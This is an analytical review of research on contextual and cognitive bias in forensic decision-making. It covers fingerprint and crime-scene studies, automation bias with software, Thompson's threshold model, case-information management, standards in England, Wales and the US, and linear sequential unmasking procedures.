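Aggadi and colleagues looked for other reasons examiners differ in how much agreement they require. They asked 56 American examiners to make 40 comparisons, most of them from two sequences that revealed a latent print a little at a time. Examiners who reported more stress made more identifications, and so did those with a stronger need for closure, meaning a desire for definite answers. All the pairs were mated, so the additional identifications were correct. The researchers measured stress rather than changing it, so they could not show that it caused the difference.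 Still, the result suggests that two competent examiners could give different answers on a borderline print for reasons unrelated to the print.

In the most direct recent test of hiding case information, *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024) gave fingerprint examiners and students varying amounts of information before they compared matching and non-matching fingerprints and shoe marks. Withholding the case information, or removing only the irrelevant parts, had no detectable effect. The examiners did better than the students on fingerprints but no better on shoe marks. Pena and colleagues therefore urge caution about using students to study forensic decisions, which also weakens the case for applying Dror's student results to professionals.

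This null result makes it harder to treat the 2006 studies as an estimate of how ordinary case information affects most examiners, though it does not show that context is harmless.

### Counting the studies and judging their quality

Researchers have looked for similar effects in many kinds of forensic work. A 2019 systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, quoted in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025), found that 29 studies in 14 disciplines demonstrated an influence of confirmation bias. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2017) had already listed evidence of contextual bias in the examination of documents, bite marks, bloodstains, bones and DNA as well as fingerprints.

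Enough studies have found the effect that it is probably not peculiar to one laboratory or one type of evidence. But we can't infer from the number of studies how large the effect is, or how often it leads to a wrong conclusion in a real case. If researchers are more likely to publish positive results, that number will also make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The studies also have methodological weaknesses, several of which Curley, Munro and colleagues list in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, drawing on Cooper and Meterko's review. Many samples were small. Some researchers used statistical tests on numbers too low to give reliable results, and none explained how they had randomly assigned participants. Participants also knew different amounts about the purpose of the research, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

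The samples are small because it is hard to test examiners without their knowledge. Researchers need access to the examiners' old cases, help from their managers and a way to slip the prints into normal work. Dror and Charlton could do this for only a handful of people. But small studies can detect only large effects. Dror and Charlton had 24 decisions with the misleading information and 24 without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in changed decisions from 10% to 20%, they would have needed about 200 of each.

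Participants in larger experiments usually know that they are in a study. Curley and colleagues note that many experiments also leave out the tools and conditions of normal casework, so they show what people can do with a set of images rather than how a laboratory performs. These objections apply less to the Mayfield study, where the examiners worked in their usual surroundings and did not know about the test. Its main weaknesses were its small size, the strength of the story and the lack of a control group.

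Another objection is that the 2006 studies used real cases, so nobody knew for certain who had left the prints, and the two outside experts could have been wrong. This matters most when an examiner changes to "cannot decide", which may have been the right answer all along. When an examiner changes from identification to exclusion, one of the two conclusions must be false, regardless of who left the print.

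Curley and colleagues argue that a biased decision can still be correct. If most suspects who confess are guilty, an examiner who leans towards identification after hearing about a confession will often be right. However, they also describe an experiment in which Searston, Tangen and Eva taught participants a false association between the case information and the correct answer. Participants became less accurate when the information was familiar. Whether context helps therefore depends on how reliable it is, and a fingerprint examiner is poorly placed to judge that.

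The Open University notes in a summary of Curley and colleagues' review that if a confession has influenced the examiner, jurors can count the same evidence twice, even when the confession is reliable.

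## Whether awareness, experience or technology protects an examiner from bias

A laboratory can keep irrelevant information from its examiners or trust them to disregard it. Trusting them is cheaper, and it appeals to examiners who think bias affects only other people.

People recognise bias in others more readily than in themselves, a tendency that Pronin, Lin and Ross described in 2002 and that psychologists call the bias blind spot. *Anything You Can Do, I Can Do Better*, which concerns psychologists who give opinions in court cases, notes that people also continue to believe that introspection reduces their bias. But Dror points out that expectations often shape perception automatically and without people's awareness. The examiner who dropped her objection to Adam's print after seeing his score would remember studying the ridges but not being swayed by the score.

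In 2017 Kukucka, Kassin, Zapf and Dror published *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, a survey of 403 forensic examiners in 21 countries. Of these, 71% considered cognitive bias a concern in forensic science as a whole, 52% in their own field, and only 26% thought it influenced their own judgments. At least 45% therefore saw a problem in forensic science but not in their own work.

Some of that fall would occur even if no examiner had a blind spot. An examiner who worries only about bite marks can agree that forensic science has a problem, and a DNA analyst may be right that her field has less of one. A minority of examiners in each field may even be biased, with the rest correct to exempt themselves. But an unbiased examiner and a biased one who can't notice the bias would give the same answer, so a laboratory can learn very little from an examiner's confidence that they are unbiased.

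Dror (2020), in *Cognitive and Human Factors in Expert Decision Making*, lists six misconceptions about bias. Two are that bias is a matter of dishonesty or of incompetence, confined to a few "bad apples". The other four are that experts are immune, that technology removes bias, that only other people are biased, and that willpower can overcome it. The first two may help explain the survey results, since people who see bias as misconduct are likely to take a question about it as an accusation.

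### Willpower and training

Dror calls the belief that willpower can overcome bias an illusion of control, and argues that trying to suppress a bias can strengthen it. An examiner who tries not to think about a confession has to keep it in mind to check whether she is succeeding. She also can't tell how much it has already influenced her, so she doesn't know how much to correct.

In the 2006 experiment with the false Mayfield story, four of the five examiners changed their decisions despite an instruction to ignore the background. This is good evidence that good intentions are not enough to prevent bias. But the experiment had no comparison group without that instruction, so it can't show whether the instruction helped a little, did nothing or made matters worse.

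Teaching people a better way to compare prints may not solve the problem either. *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees* (2022) examined a different source of bias, the tendency to miss things that rarely occur. For example, if nearly every pair a verifier sees is a true match, the occasional non-match is easy to overlook. The researchers told some participants to compare the prints feature by feature, a technique that has helped in other visual tasks, but the effect persisted in both the trainees and the novices who used it. For faces, Stewart and Kukucka say it is unclear whether training can meaningfully improve matching ability.

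Training about bias can still have a use, because an examiner who accepts that she could be biased has more reason to tolerate procedures that hide information from her. Fewer than half of the examiners in the 2017 survey supported blind testing. But a laboratory that lectures its staff on bias and changes nothing else has little reason to expect better decisions.

### Experience

Dror argues that experience can make bias worse, because experts have learned what to attend to and what to expect. This makes them fast and usually accurate, but it also means that they bring more expectations to the evidence than beginners do. Temple Law's *BRAIN LESSONS*, a summary of Dror's 2020 article, gives his example of a pathologist who knows that deaths by hanging are mostly suicides, and so may overlook the signs of a rare murder by hanging or never look for them.

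The Dutch researchers Van den Eeden, de Poot and van Koppen (2016), in *Forensic expectations*, hung a mannequin in the stairwell of a police training house to stage a murder that the killer had disguised as suicide. They photographed the ground floor so that participants could explore it on a computer. The participants were 58 crime scene investigators with an average of 8.5 years' experience of serious crimes.

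One group of investigators read that the death was a supposed suicide and that the woman had a history of depression. Another read that it was a supposed murder, that domestic violence had been reported at the address, and that a witness had seen a man leave the house. A third group received no indication either way. The investigators gave a first impression from four photographs, spent up to 30 minutes exploring the scene, listed the traces they wanted to secure, and said what they thought had most likely happened.

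| Information beforehand | First impression was suicide | Murder most likely after investigating | Average traces secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 17 of 19 | 5 of 19 | 12.9 |
| No indication | 15 of 19 | 8 of 19 | 15.3 |
| Murder | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 17.8 |

The investigators' views of what had happened differed in line with the information they received, but with so few people in each group, the differences were not statistically significant overall. The murder group did secure significantly more traces than the suicide group. That could matter a great deal in a real case, because nobody can go back for a missed trace once the police have released the scene.

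It is debatable how much of this is bias. A crime scene investigator has to decide where to look, and a sighting of a man leaving the house is a kind of evidence, so some of the information was relevant to the task, unlike a confession in a fingerprint comparison. The murder group was also right more often because its information was true. The experiment shows that experienced investigators rely on what they are told, which is a problem mainly when the information is false.

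The information had no detectable effect on which of the planted clues the investigators secured. Van den Eeden and colleagues suggest this is partly because investigators collect traces by routine, looking in roughly the same places for each type of case. If so, the protection came from a procedure that left less to individual judgment. They also acknowledge that the clues may not have been distinctive enough to reveal a difference, since an investigator would want much the same items tested under either theory.

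To find out whether experience had helped, the same researchers compared 58 investigators with 36 students in *The Forensic Confirmation Bias* (van den Eeden, de Poot and van Koppen, 2019). The investigators appear to be the same people as in the first study, so the two papers are not independent evidence about experts. Prior information again affected first impressions and the number of traces secured, and the researchers found no sign that the experts did better. The students secured more of the traces related to the crime and were more confident in their first impressions. Most people in both groups first thought of suicide, so people evidently don't need years of casework to expect a hanging to be a suicide.

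This is weaker evidence against a protective effect of experience than it looks. The 36 students were divided among three versions of the story, leaving about 12 in each group, too few to rule out a moderate difference from the experts. Experience was also confounded with training. According to Luther, in *The Effects of Bias on Crime Scene Investigators*, the students were near the end of a forensic science degree and had taken classes on bias, while the investigators had little or no knowledge of the subject. If classes and experience each gave some protection, the two groups could have had similar results. The study can't distinguish this from the explanation its authors favour, that neither helped much. Adding a group of students without the classes, or of investigators with them, would have made the result much easier to interpret.

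*The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, the fingerprint study of rare outcomes, had a larger sample, and its 116 forensic trainees were no less susceptible than novices. It did not test practising examiners, but it suggests that professionals are probably just as susceptible, partly because qualified doctors looking for cancer are as prone to the effect as medical students.

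There is better evidence that examiners are skilled than that they are immune to bias. Pena and colleagues, for example, found that examiners outperformed students on fingerprints. Skill could reduce bias indirectly, because bias has the most influence when evidence is ambiguous, and a print that puzzles a student may be clear to an examiner. But some prints will always be hard for examiners too, and these are the ones on which a laboratory would most like to rely on their experience. Green, Wieners and Massey had plenty of experience when they misidentified Mayfield.

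### Technology

Dror argues that technology does not necessarily protect against bias, even though a program has no opinion about whether the suspect is guilty. The software may have biases of its own, as researchers have found in face recognition, and people still choose its inputs and interpret its results.

The toxicology example that Temple Law quotes from his 2020 article shows how this can happen even when the instrument works well. A laboratory receives a sample from a dead man with a note saying that he used heroin and that the case is an overdose. The analyst skips the usual screening and measures only heroin and related drugs. The measurements may be accurate, but nobody has looked for fentanyl. Similarly, an examiner decides which minutiae to mark before a fingerprint search and how much agreement to require afterwards, and an analyst using DNA mixture software must choose some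 of its inputs.

Dror calls this room for judgment "forensic degrees of freedom" and argues that more of them create more opportunity for bias. That is also the best argument for software. Given the same image and settings, a matching program will ordinarily return the same score whether or not the suspect has confessed. Human examiners are less consistent, as the 2012 retest showed. Developers can also test a program on millions of pairs with known answers, far more than a laboratory could ask an examiner to compare. So well-tested software does remove discretion from the step it performs, and Dror claims only that this doesn't guarantee that the whole process is free of bias. How much the software helps depends on what is left for people to do. If it settles the easy comparisons and leaves the ambiguous ones to an examiner, most of the opportunity for bias will remain.

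Better software may also make people check it less. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. More automation bias need not mean more errors overall. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, a program is wrong in ten and its user catches half of the mistakes, so five get through. A better program is wrong in one case and its user never catches the mistake, so one gets through. The second arrangement is safer, although its user is more biased and adds nothing as a check.

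### When people reject the machine's advice

People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In a database search, this could lead an examiner to dismiss the right candidate.

Kahn and colleagues tested for both errors among 236 US Army cadets at West Point and 702 members of the public from nine countries. The members of the public were all 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had ten or seven seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then usually gave them advice, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer. The main analysis covered the AI's advice in the five easier rounds.

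| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed incorrect advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected correct advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

On these figures, the public rejected good advice five times as often as they accepted bad advice, and the cadets did so 11 times as often. However, the rejection percentages are probably too high. The paper describes an analysis of advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of trials is about what one would expect if the analysis included all the AI advice in those rounds. "Rejected" seems to mean only that the participant did not switch answers, so someone who was right from the start and then heard the AI agree would count as having rejected correct advice.

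A rough correction is possible for the cadets if we assume that half of their 516 trials came with correct advice and that their first answers were right 77% of the time, as in the practice rounds. Correct advice would then have contradicted about 59 answers, and cadets changed about 29 of them, so they rejected roughly half of the corrections they needed. By the same reasoning, they accepted about one in ten of the wrong suggestions that contradicted them. The main finding therefore probably still holds, even though 44% does not measure what it appears to.

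The percentages for following bad advice understate how often people did so when the advice was wrong, because they are shares of all the trials, including those in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with incorrect advice and adjusted for differences between the samples, the rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

The researchers suggest that the cadets' military and AI training may explain their lower rate, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Skill could also explain it, since the cadets were much better at the task from the start. The public got only 52% of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing between two answers. The adjustment accounted for practice scores, but the cadets also took the test three years later and differed from the public in many ways besides their training. Even if the training did lower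 their rate, it did not make them noticeably more willing to accept correct advice.

Fingerprint examiners work under different conditions, so this result doesn't show that they are more likely to ignore AFIS than to defer to it. An examiner may spend hours on a comparison, and a close non-match can be harder to dismiss than a wrong label on an aircraft. The order of events may matter more. The participants had already committed to an answer when they received the advice, which gave them something to defend, while an examiner usually sees the software's candidates before forming any view about whose print it is.

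Stewart and Kukucka showed volunteers the scores while they compared the faces, which is closer to the order of a real search. On a seven-point scale of similarity to the perpetrator, the volunteers rated the face with the highest score 4.21 on average and the face with the lowest score 3.20, although the scores were random. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that the order caused the difference in their results, but they give laboratories some reason to have examiners record a judgment before seeing the algorithm's score.

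## Deciding what case information an examiner may see

Telling an examiner to disregard a confession is unreliable, so a laboratory may prefer not to tell her about it. The laboratory then has to decide what she does need to know, because an examiner who learns nothing about the surface a print came from may misread the print.

A widely used test for what examiners may see comes from *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* (2015), by the National Commission on Forensic Science, a short-lived advisory body to the US Justice Department. The Commission held that examiners "should rely solely on task-relevant information" when they analyse evidence.

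### The test applied to a fingerprint

Task-relevant information helps an examiner draw a conclusion from the physical evidence itself. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, expresses the Commission's test in terms of probability. Let *E* be what the examiner observes in the two prints, *H* the proposition that they have the same source, and *A* the proposition that they have different sources. The examiner has to judge how probable *E* would be if *H* were true, written p(E|H), and how probable it would be if *A* were true, written p(E|A). A piece of case information, *CI*, is task-relevant if it changes either probability:

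p(E|H, CI) ≠ p(E|H) or p(E|A, CI) ≠ p(E|A).

If it changes neither, it is task-irrelevant, even if it is strong evidence of guilt.

In an invented case, Adam's print resembles one that a burglar left on a window frame. If the frame is curved, the latent print may look distorted, so some differences from Adam's print would be unsurprising even if he had left it. The surface is therefore task-relevant. The method used to make the print visible is too, because powder can make a ridge ending look like a split. Gibb and Riemen also count the item and the print's position on it as task-relevant.

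Suppose Adam has confessed. If he left the print, the ridges should agree closely whether or not he confessed. If he didn't, a false confession won't make his ridges more like the burglar's. The confession therefore fails the test, as do his criminal record and the detective's belief that he did it. Thompson's list of irrelevant information also includes another examiner's identification of the suspect from a different item at the same scene. That identification makes it more likely that Adam was in the house, but it doesn't change how similar these two prints should look if he left this one, or how similar they should look if he didn't.

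### Where the test is harder to apply

Some information passes the test but is still likely to bias the examiner. She needs to know if a print is in blood, because blood affects how the ridges appear, but she then also learns that someone was probably hurt. Researchers at CSAFE, a US centre for forensic statistics, suggest that examiners might see such information only after making some preliminary judgments, as in linear sequential unmasking.

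A detective's theory can contain both useful and irrelevant information for an examiner. Suppose the detective thinks that Adam pulled himself in by the frame. The movement is useful to know about, because a hard, sliding grip can smear a print, but Adam's name is not. Someone who knows the test can pass on the theory with "the burglar" in place of the name.

What an examiner may see also depends on what she has to decide. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, separates questions about the source of a trace from questions about the activity that left it. If Adam says that he cleaned the windows the week before the burglary, his account is irrelevant to whether the print is his, but it matters a great deal to whether the print's position fits cleaning better than climbing in. The examiner could decide whether the print is Adam's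 before she hears his account.

Unlike a confession, an algorithm's similarity score is calculated from the prints. Pairs from the same finger tend to score higher, so the score carries information about the source, but it adds nothing to what is already in the two images. An examiner who weighs the ridge detail and then treats a high score as further support may count the same detail twice.

The algorithm's score could still help an examiner who has overlooked something. To use it properly, she would need to know how often same-source and different-source pairs receive such a score when the latent print is of similar quality. Without those figures, she can't tell how much weight to give it, so there is a good case for withholding it at least until she has reached her own conclusion. A candidate's rank is even harder to interpret because it depends on who else is in the database.

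The fact that a database search produced the candidate passes the test, because it makes a close resemblance less surprising if he is innocent. A laboratory could tell the examiner about the search and the size of the database without revealing the candidate's score or rank.

Analysts disagree about what case information they need. Gardner, Kelley and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions of Task Relevance in Forensic Science*, asked 183 practising analysts from various disciplines whether each of 16 kinds of information was essential, irrelevant, or not essential but something they would review if available. Forensic chemists split about equally among the three answers on the type of offence. Analysts agreed more about details of suspects and victims, which they tended to call irrelevant. Crime scene investigators considered far more information essential, which is reasonable because they have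 to decide where to look.

### The argument that context improves accuracy

One objection to withholding information is that a biased judgment can still be correct, as Curley and colleagues point out. *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* (2015), a post on a forensic science and law blog, similarly notes that statisticians often use biased estimators because these tend to come closer to the true value.

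Some experimental evidence supports this objection. In *A Biased Opinion*, participants compared fingerprints after seeing a DNA result that pointed to the right answer, pointed to the wrong one or was inconclusive. The DNA results had more influence when the comparisons were harder. On those comparisons, misleading results reduced accuracy when participants were otherwise doing well, and correct results improved it when they were doing worse.

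Thompson accepts that irrelevant information might help an examiner make more correct decisions, but he argues that it can still make each identification weaker evidence. In his model, the examiner declares an identification if the similarity she perceives between two prints exceeds her threshold. Same-source pairs usually look more similar than different-source pairs, but the two groups overlap. Hearing about a confession may lead her to lower the threshold, perhaps without noticing.

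The following illustration uses invented figures. Suppose that perceived similarity follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and that the averages are 0 for non-mated pairs and 3 for mated pairs. If the threshold is *t*, then

correct identification rate = 1 − Φ(t − 3),

false identification rate = 1 − Φ(t),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a reported match, which is how many times more often the examiner identifies a mated pair than a non-mated one.

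| Threshold | Mated pairs identified | Non-mated pairs identified | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 54% | 0.19% | about 290 |
| 2.3 | 76% | 1.07% | about 71 |

With 100 pairs of each kind, the lower threshold would produce 22 more correct identifications and about one more false one. Correct identifications would rise by 40%, but false ones would become almost six times as common. Each identification would therefore be only about a quarter as strong as before, even though the examiner would seem to have improved.

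A court that doesn't know the examiner lowered her threshold because of the confession will give the identification too much weight. For simplicity, this example assumes that Adam is guilty if and only if he left the print. Suppose the odds that he is guilty start at 1 to 100, and his confession multiplies them by 10. A jury that thinks the fingerprint match multiplies them by another 290 will reach odds of 29 to 1, or a 97% probability of guilt. With the lowered threshold, the correct multiplier is 71, which gives odds of about 7 to 1, or 88%. The jury would put the chance that Adam is innocent at 3% when it is about 12%.

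If an examiner lowers her threshold for an identification because she knows the suspect confessed, a jury that also hears the confession counts it twice. The jury can't correct for this because she reports "identification" whichever threshold she used. Thompson and others call this the criminalist's paradox, because an examiner who tries to be right more often can make the court more likely to be wrong.

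Thompson fitted the model to an earlier accuracy test by Ulery's group and estimated that the examiners had set their threshold at 2.97 standard deviations above the non-mated average. He calculated a likelihood ratio of about 500 at that threshold, about 250 at 2.75 and 38.7 at 2. The parameters he reports give somewhat lower ratios, about 430, 230 and 37, but these also fall as the threshold drops.

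Thompson then built a simple model of a legal system in which an eyewitness picks out 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones. The court convicts if the eyewitness and the examiner both identify the suspect. If the eyewitness identifies the suspect but the fingerprint comparison is inconclusive, it convicts half the time. Otherwise it acquits. When Thompson lowered the examiner's identification threshold from 3 to 2 and her exclusion threshold from 1.25 to 0.25, the conviction rate rose from 62.4% to 74.4% for guilty suspects and from 1.6% to 6.3% for innocent ones.

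False identifications account for few of those wrongful convictions. At the lower threshold, the examiner identifies about 2.3% of innocent suspects and the eyewitness picks out 30% of these, which makes up only 0.7 of the 6.3 percentage points. The rest are innocent suspects with an inconclusive fingerprint result. The conviction rates therefore depend heavily on the assumption that a court would convict half of the people in that position, although the fall in the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on it.

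The model also partly supports the objection. Thompson scored each set of outcomes, treating a wrongful conviction as ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. The strictest threshold scored best when only 10% of suspects were guilty, but the loosest scored best when 90% were. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) presents his analysis as an answer to "errant forensic logic", which makes it sound more one-sided than it is.

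For a database search, the same reasoning favours a strict threshold, since nearly everyone on the candidate list must be innocent. Thompson doubts that examiners could adjust their thresholds well even where most suspects are guilty, because they hear about the other evidence from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or slanted. He also thinks weighing the whole case is not their job, and that any examiner who does so should at least disclose it.

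Some examiners, particularly in Europe, can avoid the threshold by reporting a likelihood ratio instead of an identification. But a confession might also lead an examiner to give a higher ratio, so Thompson recommends withholding irrelevant information for either kind of report.

The model shows what would happen if an examiner's threshold moved, but it does not show how far a confession moves it in practice. Thompson acknowledges that little is known about the thresholds examiners use in casework, and the experiments on case information are too small and inconsistent to show how large that effect is.

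### What laboratories ask the police

Much of the irrelevant information reaches examiners because their own laboratories request it. For *Do evidence submission forms expose latent print examiners to task-irrelevant information?*, Gardner, Kelley and colleagues (2019) collected 97 forms that police use to submit evidence to 148 accredited US laboratories. Many of the forms requested information with no direct relevance to comparing latent prints, and 16.5% requested information with a high potential for bias and no discernible relevance.

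In preliminary results from the same project, CSAFE reported that nearly all of the 105 forms had spaces for a description of the offence and for the suspect's name, age, sex, race and criminal history. Some included the question "Is the suspect a flight risk?" A detective may have a good reason to record the answer, but it can't help an examiner compare prints.

Blank forms show what information laboratories request, but not what police write or what examiners read. The same form could be harmless if a clerk files it but a serious problem if it reaches the examiner with the print. Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2023) surveyed practising examiners in *What types of information can and do latent print examiners review?* and found little agreement even about what information examiners could access, which varied with their employer and role.

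Submission forms can still expose examiners to information they don't need. The Latent Print Laboratory's *Evidence Submission Form* (2026), which took effect in March, has columns for the surface and the powder or chemical used, both of which an examiner needs. It also has space for a brief description of the crime and for each person of interest's name, age, sex, race and New York State identification number. The laboratory may need the identification number to find the person's reference prints, but someone other than the examiner can look them up.

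### The case manager

A case manager can hold the full file and deal with the police so that the examiner doesn't have to. The case manager needs to know about the case to choose which items to test and in what order. For example, if the burglar came in through a window, it makes sense to start with the window frame.

The examiner then receives the latent print image, with a note of the item it came from, its position, the surface and the development method. For the comparison, the case manager can supply reference prints under a number instead of a name. The manager removes the suspect's personal details and criminal record, any confession or alibi, the results of other forensic tests and the detective's opinion. CSAFE describes a stricter version in which the examiner receives only the prints. By the Commission's test, that withholds too much, because the surface and the development method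 can help her interpret the print.

Redacting the form is not enough if the same details appear elsewhere. Gibb and Riemen recommend removing irrelevant information before the AFIS search, since examiners often upload case information with the latent print. Calls from detectives should also go to the case manager, because even a remark about needing a name quickly can pressure an examiner.

This arrangement takes staff time, and it gives the case manager considerable influence. A manager who is convinced of Adam's guilt might send only the prints most likely to implicate him. The manager might also remove something the examiner needs, such as the fact that Adam cut his finger after the police took his reference print. Examiners should therefore be able to ask for more information, and the laboratory should record each request and what the examiner receives.

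A small laboratory may not be able to afford a separate case manager. If it has two examiners, each can manage the other's cases. An examiner who works alone can redesign the submission form so that the police put the surface and development method on one page and everything else on another, which the examiner doesn't read until the comparison is finished. CSAFE also suggests setting up the laboratory's records system to show people only the information they need for their role. Limiting what examiners know is harder where fingerprint examiners also attend crime scenes, as they do in some US agencies. An examiner who has been to the scene can't forget what she saw, so a colleague or a neighbouring laboratory would have to do the comparison.

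There is little evidence about how much these measures affect examiners' conclusions, and Pena and colleagues detected no effect. The stronger argument for a case manager is that the court can treat the fingerprint result as separate from the rest of the evidence.

### What the standards require in 2026

The Commission could only advise, and it no longer exists. England and Wales have binding rules in the Forensic Science Regulator's *Code of Practice* (2025). Parliament approved the current version, which came into force on 2 October 2025. The Regulator can investigate a laboratory and issue a compliance notice if its work creates a substantial risk to an investigation or to the course of justice. In the Code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

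| What the Code says about bias and case information | Status |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint units have procedures to guard against cognitive bias | Required |
| Their checks of critical findings include some blind checking | Required |
| Practitioners request the task-relevant information they need, as far as practicable | Required |
| Practitioners consider releasing other information in phases, as far as practicable | Required |
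| Laboratories assess where cognitive bias could arise, and hold back other information until the stages it might influence are complete | Recommended |

The Code requires fingerprint units, and even practitioners who work alone, to guard against bias, but it gives them some choice about how. The Regulator's examples of safeguards are blind examination or verification, and training and awareness. A unit could apparently let its examiners read about a confession and still comply, as long as it had other safeguards.

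The Regulator's 2026 guidance on interpretation says that experts should mitigate conscious and subconscious bias. A laboratory that departs from the guidance doesn't automatically breach the Code, but it must be able to show that it meets the Code's requirements in another way.

The Regulator describes the guidance as broadly compatible with Part 4 of ISO 21043 (2025), the international forensic science standard, which covers interpretation. Some of the Regulator's recommendations are more specific than the standard's, and others have no equivalent in it. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law, contract or accreditation body makes them compulsory. The Code bases accreditation on older ISO standards for laboratories and inspection bodies, not on ISO 21043.

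The United States has no equivalent of the Regulator. OSAC, a standards organisation that NIST runs, keeps a registry of forensic standards and encourages laboratories to adopt them, but listing a standard there does not make it binding. OSAC's *Effects of contextual information during friction ridge examinations* (approved September 2025) calls for more research on how case information affects fingerprint examiners, which it ranks as a medium priority. It says the research could support new OSAC documents, such as specific recommendations on revealing information in sequence.

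OSAC has good reason to want better evidence before recommending a demanding procedure. But laboratories don't need to wait for that evidence to stop asking whether a suspect is a flight risk, since the answer can't help an examiner compare fingerprints and removing the question takes almost no effort.

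## Recording the evidence before seeing a candidate

A laboratory can withhold a confession from its fingerprint examiner, but not the reference print, because she has to compare it with the latent print. The reference print can still bias her, as the circular reasoning in the Mayfield case showed. Similar problems arise with other unclear evidence. For example, Dror recommends that jurors first hear an audio recording without its transcript, because the transcript could influence what they hear.

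The usual remedy is to show the examiner the reference print only after she has documented the latent print. This differs from blinding, which hides information, because she eventually sees everything she needs. In a commentary on Lockhart and Satya-Murti's *Diagnosing crime and diagnosing disease*, a developer of the method objected that the article had confused the two.

### From DNA to any kind of evidence

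Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed the idea for DNA analysis. The analyst first works out which alleles (variants of a genetic marker) a crime scene sample contains, how many people contributed to it, and how likely it is that the test missed some alleles. She writes down which alleles would include or exclude a person. She sees the profiles of people whose DNA is expected in the sample, such as the victim, only after she has done this. She then calculates how common the remaining possible profiles are in the population, and looks at the suspect's profile last.

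An analyst who records her interpretation of the sample before seeing a candidate commits herself in advance to what would count as a match and how strong that evidence would be. Krane and colleagues pointed to cold hits as proof that this is feasible. In a cold hit, a database search produces a suspect in a case that had none, so the analyst has to interpret the sample before there is anyone to compare it with.

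Sequential unmasking let analysts change their first interpretation as often as they liked if they documented the changes. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson, Meissner and colleagues, 2015) argued that documentation makes a biased change easier to see but does not prevent it. The paper's version, linear sequential unmasking (LSU), therefore limits later changes. In one form of LSU, examiners also record how confident they are in each part of the first analysis.

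Dror and Kukucka published LSU-Expanded (LSU-E) in 2021. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) explains that LSU suited work in which someone compares two items, such as fingerprints or bullets. LSU-E also covers work without such a comparison, including pathology and crime scene investigation. It aims to reduce noise (random inconsistency between judgments) as well as bias, and it adds three criteria for ordering the information an expert receives.

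### The procedure for a database search

Take the invented burglary again, in which the search returns Adam, who is innocent. Combining LSU with the arrangement that Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest for AFIS searches gives roughly this procedure:

1. **Analyse the latent print.** The examiner receives the image, the surface and the development method, but no candidate. She studies the ridges, notes any distortion and decides whether the print is fit for comparison.
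2. **Mark the features and her confidence in each.** She might use green for a feature she is certain of, yellow for one she is less sure of and red for a questionable one. Say she marks nine features, of which five are green, three yellow and one red.
3. **Lock the record.** She saves a dated copy that nobody can overwrite. If most of the marks were yellow or red, several examiners could analyse the print independently and agree on a reading before any of them saw a candidate.
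4. **Reveal the candidates.** A colleague who ran the search gives her the reference prints in random order, without ranks or scores.
5. **Compare.** She checks each reference print against the locked record.
6. **Log every change.** Adam's print has a ridge ending where she marked a split in red. She may revise the mark, but she records the change and points to something in the latent print that supports it. If the mark was green, another examiner looks at that part of the latent print without seeing Adam's.
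7. **Record a conclusion, then reveal the score.** If the score changes her mind, she has to justify the change, and both conclusions stay in the file.

### How much the examiner may change

Dror and colleagues suggested several limits on changes without settling on one. A laboratory could cap the number of changes at a proportion of the original analysis, let examiners add features but not remove them, or base the rule on the examiner's confidence in each mark. Under the last approach, an examiner could revise a tentative mark fairly easily, while a change to a confident one would trigger a blind review or be forbidden.

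These rules might have worked very differently in the Mayfield case. A cap of one-fifth would have let Green change only one of his seven original markings instead of five. A rule against removing features would presumably have stopped him turning splits into endings, but not adding the five features that were absent from the true source's finger. An examiner who leans towards identification looks for more agreement, so a rule that leaves additions unrestricted seems the weakest of the three. The effect of a confidence rule would have depended on how sure Green was of his original marks, and he had no system for recording his confidence.

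If green marks are difficult to revise, confidence ratings could also encourage examiners to use yellow whenever they can. Requiring extra examiners for prints with many low-confidence marks would partly offset this, because excessive caution would then create more work for the laboratory.

Dror and colleagues support tracking changes by citing an FBI study in which an erroneous identification involved substantial revisions to the first analysis. One error can't establish that heavy revision predicts mistakes without a comparison with correct identifications. A laboratory that kept locked records could make that comparison by checking whether examiners revised more, or revised marks they had been more confident about, in cases that turned out to be wrong.

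### Deciding what comes first

LSU-E orders information by three criteria. *Biasing power* is how strongly the information might push an examiner towards a particular conclusion. *Objectivity* is how little its meaning depends on the beliefs of the person interpreting it. *Relevance* is how central it is to the task. An examiner should start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information.

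Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned these criteria into a worksheet, mainly for case managers and the staff who receive evidence. The user names a piece of information and its source, rates it from 1 to 5 on each criterion, explains the ratings and writes down a plan for limiting any harm. Low ratings are better on all three scales, so the worksheet in effect measures subjectivity and irrelevance. For Adam's case it might look like this:

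| Information | Source | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent print | Window frame | 1 | 4 | 1 | Analyse and record first |
| Surface and development method | Laboratory notes | 1 | 1 | 1 | Supply with the latent print |
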